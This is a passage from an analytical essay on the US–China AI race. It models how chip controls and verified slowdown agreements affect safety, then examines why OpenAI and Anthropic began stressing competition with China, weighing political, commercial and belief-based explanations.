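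This reply refutes the claim that labs started the race, but Werner's argument requires only that they intensify it, which the reply does not refute. In the racing model, competition exists whenever enmity is above zero, but the danger depends on how much enmity there is. Statements that the winner will dominate everyone else give the other side a reason to think losing would be worse than it had assumed.

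Werner's evidence is stronger against export controls than against rhetoric. China restricted gallium and germanium exports and spent more on its chip industry after the United States had cut off its access to advanced chips. Those responses do not show that an essay by Altman or Amodei changed anything in Beijing, because losing the chips would have given China a reason to act even if no American executive had ever called AI a race.

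In the model, chip controls can raise or lower safety. Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.2 and faces an enmity of 0.4, which gives a safety level of 0.5. If controls double the lead to 0.4 and leave enmity unchanged, the project becomes completely safe. If they double both, safety stays at 0.5. If they raise the lead by half, to 0.3, but double enmity, safety falls to 0.375. The fourth premise is therefore true only if the lead grows proportionally more than enmity, and no one has good evidence about how much controls or rhetoric have changed China's enmity.

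Tegmark's objection, that the winner may be unable to control what it builds, would apply even if the race became no more hostile.

### Slowing down by agreement

The main alternative to using a national lead to gain time for safety is for the United States and China to slow down together and check that both are doing so. Armstrong and colleagues mention that friendlier teams might agree to take more precautions than a race would allow. They do not work out what such an agreement would require, but extending their model gives some idea.

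In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's expected payoff from racing is 0.25 and the runner-up's is 0.05. If both teams promise full safety and keep their word, those payoffs quadruple to 1 and 0.2. But the runner-up has a strong incentive to cheat. If the leader takes every precaution, the runner-up can win with a safety level just under 0.8, which raises its expected payoff from 0.2 to almost 0.8.

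Suppose inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *p*, after which both teams return to the race. The runner-up keeps its promise if

0.8(1 − *p*) + 0.05*p* < 0.2, which means *p* > 0.8.

Inspectors would have to catch more than four in five cheats. If enmity were 0.4, they would need to catch only two in five. For any lead smaller than the enmity, the algebra gives a required chance of detection equal to the enmity, so a longer lead within that range does not change the requirement.

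This result counts somewhat against Anthropic's expectation that talks with China will go best when America is far ahead. Anthropic was thinking of bargaining power, which the model omits, and a long lead might well persuade China to negotiate. But once the two sides have signed an agreement, a long lead reduces the runner-up's temptation to cheat less than it first appears to, because the runner-up also has less to lose if the race resumes more carefully.

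The dispute centres on whether inspectors could reach such detection rates. Amodei doubts that anyone could enforce a deal to stop. Those who think enforcement is possible argue that advanced chips are scarce enough for inspectors to count and compare with factory records, and that a large data centre is hard to hide.

Knowing what the chips were doing would be much harder. A data centre can serve customers one week and train a model the next. Researchers can also develop better algorithms through many small experiments, none of which looks like a dangerous training run. Better algorithms would gradually make a fixed limit on compute less effective. If the compute needed for a given capability fell fourfold each year, the limit would have to fall by three-quarters each year to keep models at the same level.

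Governments could avoid part of this problem by agreeing to dismantle chips, because inspectors can check that a chip is gone more easily than they can check how someone uses it. On the same assumption, removing three-quarters of the chips on both sides would set the largest training runs back by about a year. That is longer than any current estimate of the American lead, and neither country would have to let the other catch up. The one-year figure depends on nobody having a large hidden stock of chips and on researchers finding better algorithms as quickly with fewer chips. Fewer chips would probably slow their work, making the delay longer.

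The two governments would still have to agree on how to share the cuts. If each removed the same proportion, the United States would keep seven times as much compute as China, and Beijing might refuse to make its disadvantage permanent. If both accepted the same absolute limit, the United States would lose its advantage, which Amodei and most American officials would reject. Any compromise would require the United States to give up some of its lead in compute in exchange for Chinese restraint.

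An agreement could gain more time than a national lead, but it needs China's consent, while American labs could start slowing down without that consent. This is why tilmanr and Schaeffer think it is worthwhile for American companies to slow down even if no deal with China is possible. A government could also use its existing lead while it negotiates, but policies meant to extend the lead may make the negotiations harder. Tighter chip controls leave China with fewer chips for inspectors to find, but if they also raise its enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the inspectors have to be twice as good at detecting cheating.

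## Why the language changed

OpenAI and Anthropic gave mainly safety reasons for building AI in early 2023, and wrote much more about China from mid-2024. The change has four plausible explanations, which predict different things about when it should have happened and which readers should have noticed it most.

| Explanation | When the change should come | Where it should be strongest |
|---|---|---|
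| A new US government asked for advice on AI dominance | After the election of November 2024 | In papers for the White House |
| DeepSeek's R1 model showed how close China was | After 20 January 2025 | Everywhere, and at every American lab |
| The labs had commercial interests to protect | When a law, a lawsuit or a cheap competitor threatens them | In requests that would save or earn them money |
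| The labs came to believe that powerful AI was near and that nobody could stop it | When their forecasts change | Everywhere, even where the argument costs them money or favour |

### Which came first

Neither the new US government nor DeepSeek's R1 model can have started the change. Altman published his article on democratic AI almost six months before R1's release, and Amodei described his entente about three months before it. Both wrote before the 2024 US election. OpenAI's Economic Blueprint of January 2025 also preceded R1, by a week.

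The president's order on AI dominance and the release of DeepSeek's R1 probably both strengthened the labs' emphasis on competition with China. OpenAI's March 2025 submission cited both, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission.

The first explanation works better if it covers Washington as a whole, not just one president. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a 2025 survey of the debate, reproduces an Axios account in which senior Biden officials privately told reporters that every move was "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* reports that, before Trump returned to office, the investor Marc Andreessen described how policymakers who favoured regulating AI started talking about American companies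 winning once he mentioned China. The journalist Shakeel Hashim told the magazine that experienced lobbyists talk about China a lot and "are doing that because it works".

Even this broader version does not explain Anthropic's conduct under Trump. In September 2025, the administration was planning to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported that Amodei called such sales "mortgaging our future as a country". His argument for chip controls depended on powerful AI arriving within a few years. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. A company that was only trying to please the White House would have dropped Amodei's argument. Amodei also repeated his call for slower development in November 2026, after the president had rejected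 it.

The fourth explanation has some support in the history of AI safety research. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, researchers who had worried about the misuse of advanced AI in general turned their attention to China in 2021 and 2022, fearing that an authoritarian state would gain a strategic advantage if it reached AGI first. Policymakers with similar concerns then helped design the chip controls of October 2022. Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, had written about the importance of compute in a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. So the labs' leaders could have taken this view of China from people close to them, rather than in response to Trump or DeepSeek.

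Expecting AGI soon makes both a Chinese lead and a loss of control more urgent, so it does not by itself explain why a lab would write more about China than about loss of control. The lab's leaders would also have to believe that China would continue if America stopped. In January 2026, Amodei gave this as his reason for ruling out a halt.

Beliefs and interests can also be hard to separate within one person. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the widely read essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He warned that the survival of the free world was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy. Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund, worth more than $1.5 billion according to Transformer, that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. He may have invested because he believed his forecast, but the fund also gave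 him a financial reason to want others to believe it.

### An argument the industry already used

Technology companies used competition with China as an argument against regulation well before ChatGPT. *US-China AI Race* (2023), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, collected examples. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing in 2018 included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies", in case senators asked about breaking up Facebook. In 2021 an industry lobby group argued that antitrust bills would endanger national security, and twelve former defence officials made a similar argument in a letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations supported by or linked to large technology companies.

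Two years later, the institute described an "AI arms race 2.0" in *AI's False Gods* (2025). Companies had first invoked the race to resist regulation, and now they also used it to ask for investment, subsidies and export controls. The institute traces these requests to the Biden years. It also notes that Altman went from calling regulation essential to lobbying against a modest safety provision in fifteen months. Counting from his Senate testimony in May 2023, that puts the reversal in August 2024, before the election.

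This history explains why the argument was available to the labs, but not why they used it differently. OpenAI wanted relief from state laws in March 2025, while Anthropic asked for government testing but not for such relief. Anthropic had first opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, then wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. The AI Now Institute also argues that warnings about existential risk help the companies by making AI look all-powerful. If warnings about safety and warnings about China both serve commercial interests, those interests alone cannot explain why a lab moved from one to the other.

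OpenAI used the China argument with officials before it published its Charter. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer retells, Altman asked American intelligence officials for billions in public money, saying that OpenAI had to match a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's public Charter of April 2018 named no country. The official was judging only Altman's motive, but the difference between the two messages suggests that OpenAI was adapting its case to its audience years before 2024.

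Industry witnesses also used the argument in 2023 and 2024, when the labs' own essays were still mainly about safety. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic study of the Senate hearings at which Altman and Amodei first testified, identifies a recurring belief it calls "AI nationalism". This is the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests.

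### Lobbying money

Large sums have gone into spreading the argument. Responsible Statecraft reported that Meta spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". In August 2025, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. The fund opposes policies it believes would help China gain "global AI superiority". By May 2026, rival funds aligned with OpenAI and Anthropic were spending millions on candidates, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*.

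This spending shows that wealthy people in the industry expected the argument to persuade voters and legislators, but it is weak evidence of whether they believed it. Federal lobbying disclosures have the same limitation, because companies must report what they spent and on which issues, but not what they told legislators.

### One reader, many requests

The labs' March 2025 submissions to the White House allow a better comparison. The labs were all writing for the same administration within weeks of DeepSeek's release of R1, so neither the administration nor the release can explain the differences between the submissions. Just Security's topic-by-topic comparison shows that a shared concern about China led the labs to make very different requests.

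- **Chips.** Anthropic wanted tighter export controls. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thought existing controls hurt American companies "without meaningfully slowing China's progress".
- **Open models.** Three research and advocacy groups wanted America to lead in models that anyone can download, because otherwise developers in poorer countries might adopt Chinese ones with authoritarian values built in.
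- **Copyright.** OpenAI called fair use a matter of national security. The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 media organisations, wanted AI companies to agree licences with publishers.

Each organisation's requests seem to follow from its business or mission more than from anything China had done. OpenAI needed training data, and the publishers wanted payment for it. Google, which mentioned China only in a passage on patents, asked for many of the same things as OpenAI. On this evidence, commercial interest explains what the companies asked for better than it explains why they mentioned China. The research groups had no AI models to sell but used the same argument, presumably because they believed it or expected this administration to listen to it.

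### What the labs told other audiences

OpenAI kept talking about safety in public when it began talking about China. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) reports word counts from 424 articles on OpenAI's website, dated December 2015 to July 2025.

| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
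| Alignment | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Governance | 0 | 33 | 18 | 5 |

If OpenAI had kept up its early 2025 pace, it would have used "safe" and its variants about 550 times that year, fewer than in 2024 but more than in 2023. But the account of the race with China that it gave the White House in March 2025 did not discuss alignment. The contrast supports the view that OpenAI chose its language to suit its audience. Its use of "governance" fell, which fits its growing dislike of regulation, though the numbers are small.

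These are raw totals, so a year with more or longer articles will have higher numbers. "Safety" can also mean anything from parental controls to the survival of humanity. Wilfley and colleagues print yearly totals for only nine words, and "China" is not one of them, so the study cannot show when OpenAI began to write more about China.

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) studied two texts by each of seven executives and investors, published between 2017 and 2025. He marked sentences that expressed excessive faith in technology or challenged such faith, then scored each text by the difference between the two weighted counts, adjusted for length. Five of the seven became more enthusiastic about technology over time. Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's scaling policy were among the most critical texts. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* was optimistic, but tempered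 by proposals that did not rely on technology.

Pérez-Urbina measured faith in technology, not how often anyone mentioned China. Altman's Washington Post article, which warned about China, scored as only moderately enthusiastic, well below *The Intelligence Age*, an essay on AI and prosperity that Altman published two months later. The warning was therefore not simply part of a general rise in enthusiasm. Pérez-Urbina attributes that wider trend to technical breakthroughs, commercial competition, rivalry with China and a reaction against the 2023 safety debate. But he warns that two texts by one person may differ because of their audience or purpose, even if that person's views have not changed.

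Chris Lehane's message changed more clearly. In March 2025 he told the White House that state AI laws helped China because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. In May 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill requiring safety reports from AI labs, and Lehane told reporters that similar laws in several large states would amount to a national standard. The same week, he proposed a global governance system in which China could "potentially participate", Axios reported.

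OpenAI could reasonably defend its change of position on state laws by saying that it had objected to a patchwork of conflicting laws, and that similar laws solve the problem. But the rules would still be easier to enforce against American labs than Chinese ones, so the new position doesn't answer Lehane's earlier point about China. OpenAI apparently found that point less important once it could accept the laws.

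Anthropic also emphasized different things to different audiences. Amodei told Schneider in February 2025 that America might spend six months of its lead on safety, but Anthropic left this out of its submission a month later. Its public and private messages about distillation were consistent. It complained publicly in May 2026 that Chinese labs were copying American models, and its executives privately warned officials of the same thing that summer.

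It is harder to find out what the labs told their own researchers. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned two months before Altman's article. He complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had not received the resources OpenAI had promised. His complaint was about commercial pressure, so it does not explain why Altman then wrote about China, but it suggests that safety was already losing influence inside the company.

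By 2026 researchers were pressuring their leaders. In July, 1,324 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Amodei published his own call seven weeks later. He gave faster self-improvement and a dangerous incident as his reasons, which fits the fourth explanation, but he may also have been responding to his staff.

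### Two incompatible stories

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, describes the labs' position as a contradiction. In an article for the Internet Governance Project (2026), he identifies two narratives that have driven AI policy for four years. In one, AI might escape human control, so countries should slow down and cooperate. In the other, AI is a race between nations, so America should accelerate and handicap China. He finds it odd that many of the main companies "want to believe both at the same time".

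His best example is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from two of Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. Anthropic had long urged Washington to treat advanced AI as a matter of national security and to use export controls against China, and the government was now using the same kind of power against Anthropic's own products.

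Mueller is right that the two narratives imply different speeds of development. Amodei's plan to hold China back and use the time for safety reconciles them only if labs do use their lead for safety. Mueller also called it incoherent to seek international governance without China, though Amodei did propose in his September essay trying to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

The contradiction is also evidence against a simple commercial explanation. A company that cared only about sales would have had good reason not to call its product a danger to national security, since governments restrict such products. But it may have expected the benefits to outweigh that risk.

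### The charge of commercial motive

After Amodei's September essay, Chinese commentators were the most direct in accusing Anthropic of commercial motives. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that cheap, capable open models from China were threatening Anthropic's business, and that Amodei wanted restrictions to protect it. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, argued that when people believe a company's technology will decide the fate of nations, investors and officials see the company as "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and makes it harder for competitors to enter the market.

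Global Times is a state newspaper, and China has an obvious interest in discrediting chip controls. But Xiao is right that Anthropic would benefit commercially. Chinese models compete with Anthropic's on price, and measures against chip sales and distillation would weaken them. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares. Liu's reasoning suggests that its warnings could raise the share price, though investors might equally dislike a chief executive who wants to develop his product more slowly.

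Anthropic answers such charges, as it did in its dispute with Nvidia, by saying that national security comes first. Amodei points to the revenue the company gave up by cutting off Chinese-owned firms. He also wants American labs to remain liable for harm and subject to state laws, which would be expensive for Anthropic. His position on liability is better evidence against the charges than the lost revenue, because it offers Anthropic no comparable commercial advantage.

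OpenAI has less evidence to offer in its defence, apart from Altman's denial that it wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Most of what it asked for in the name of competition with China would have cut its costs or its legal risks, and it did not propose comparable burdens for itself.

A company's position on China can closely follow what it sells, as chip companies show. AMD, like Nvidia, makes its money from selling chips. Axios reported that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls, but disagreed with Amodei about sales to China and wanted more of the world to build on American technology.

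The four explanations therefore account for different parts of the change. Growing confidence that powerful AI was near, and existing concern in Washington about China, best explain why Altman and Amodei wrote as they did in 2024. Trump's return to office and the release of DeepSeek's R1 explain why the language became stronger in early 2025. Commercial interest best explains OpenAI's requests that year. A change in what Anthropic's leaders believed most easily explains the company's call for pacing, and pressure from staff probably contributed.

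### A bad motive can accompany a good argument

None of this shows whether the labs are right about China. Anthropic profits if Chinese labs have fewer chips, which is a reason to check its estimates against independent ones, but its profit doesn't affect whether fewer chips would slow those labs down. Amodei may also be sincere and still be wrong about what China will do.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes the argument that a country becomes safer by giving up AI regulation. He believes that companies and politicians promote the race because it serves their interests, but his case does not depend on their motives. He rejects three assumptions behind the argument: that the country's lead would last, that regulation would slow its companies substantially, and that the extra speed would add more security than the loss of oversight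 would remove.

Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. But a small gap in scores does not prove a short lead, and the same is true of Stanford's figure of 2.7% for 2026. Much of the research he cites on the second assumption concerns environmental rules, which may not be a good guide to AI. His third and strongest point is that rules against misuse protect a country from terrorists and criminals as well as rivals, so removing them can make it less secure even if it stays ahead. This counts against OpenAI's request for relief from state safety laws, but not against Amodei's 2026 proposals, which combine a lead with stricter rules.

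Transformer questions whether China's government is racing toward AGI. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. Leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba do say they want to build AGI, but their companies invest far less than American labs.

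This weakens the claim that Beijing is racing America to a finish line. Altman made that claim to officials in 2017, and OpenAI came close to repeating it in 2025. It weakens Amodei's argument less, because he needs only the premise that a Chinese company might build powerful AI and that the government, whatever its current plans, could then take control of it.
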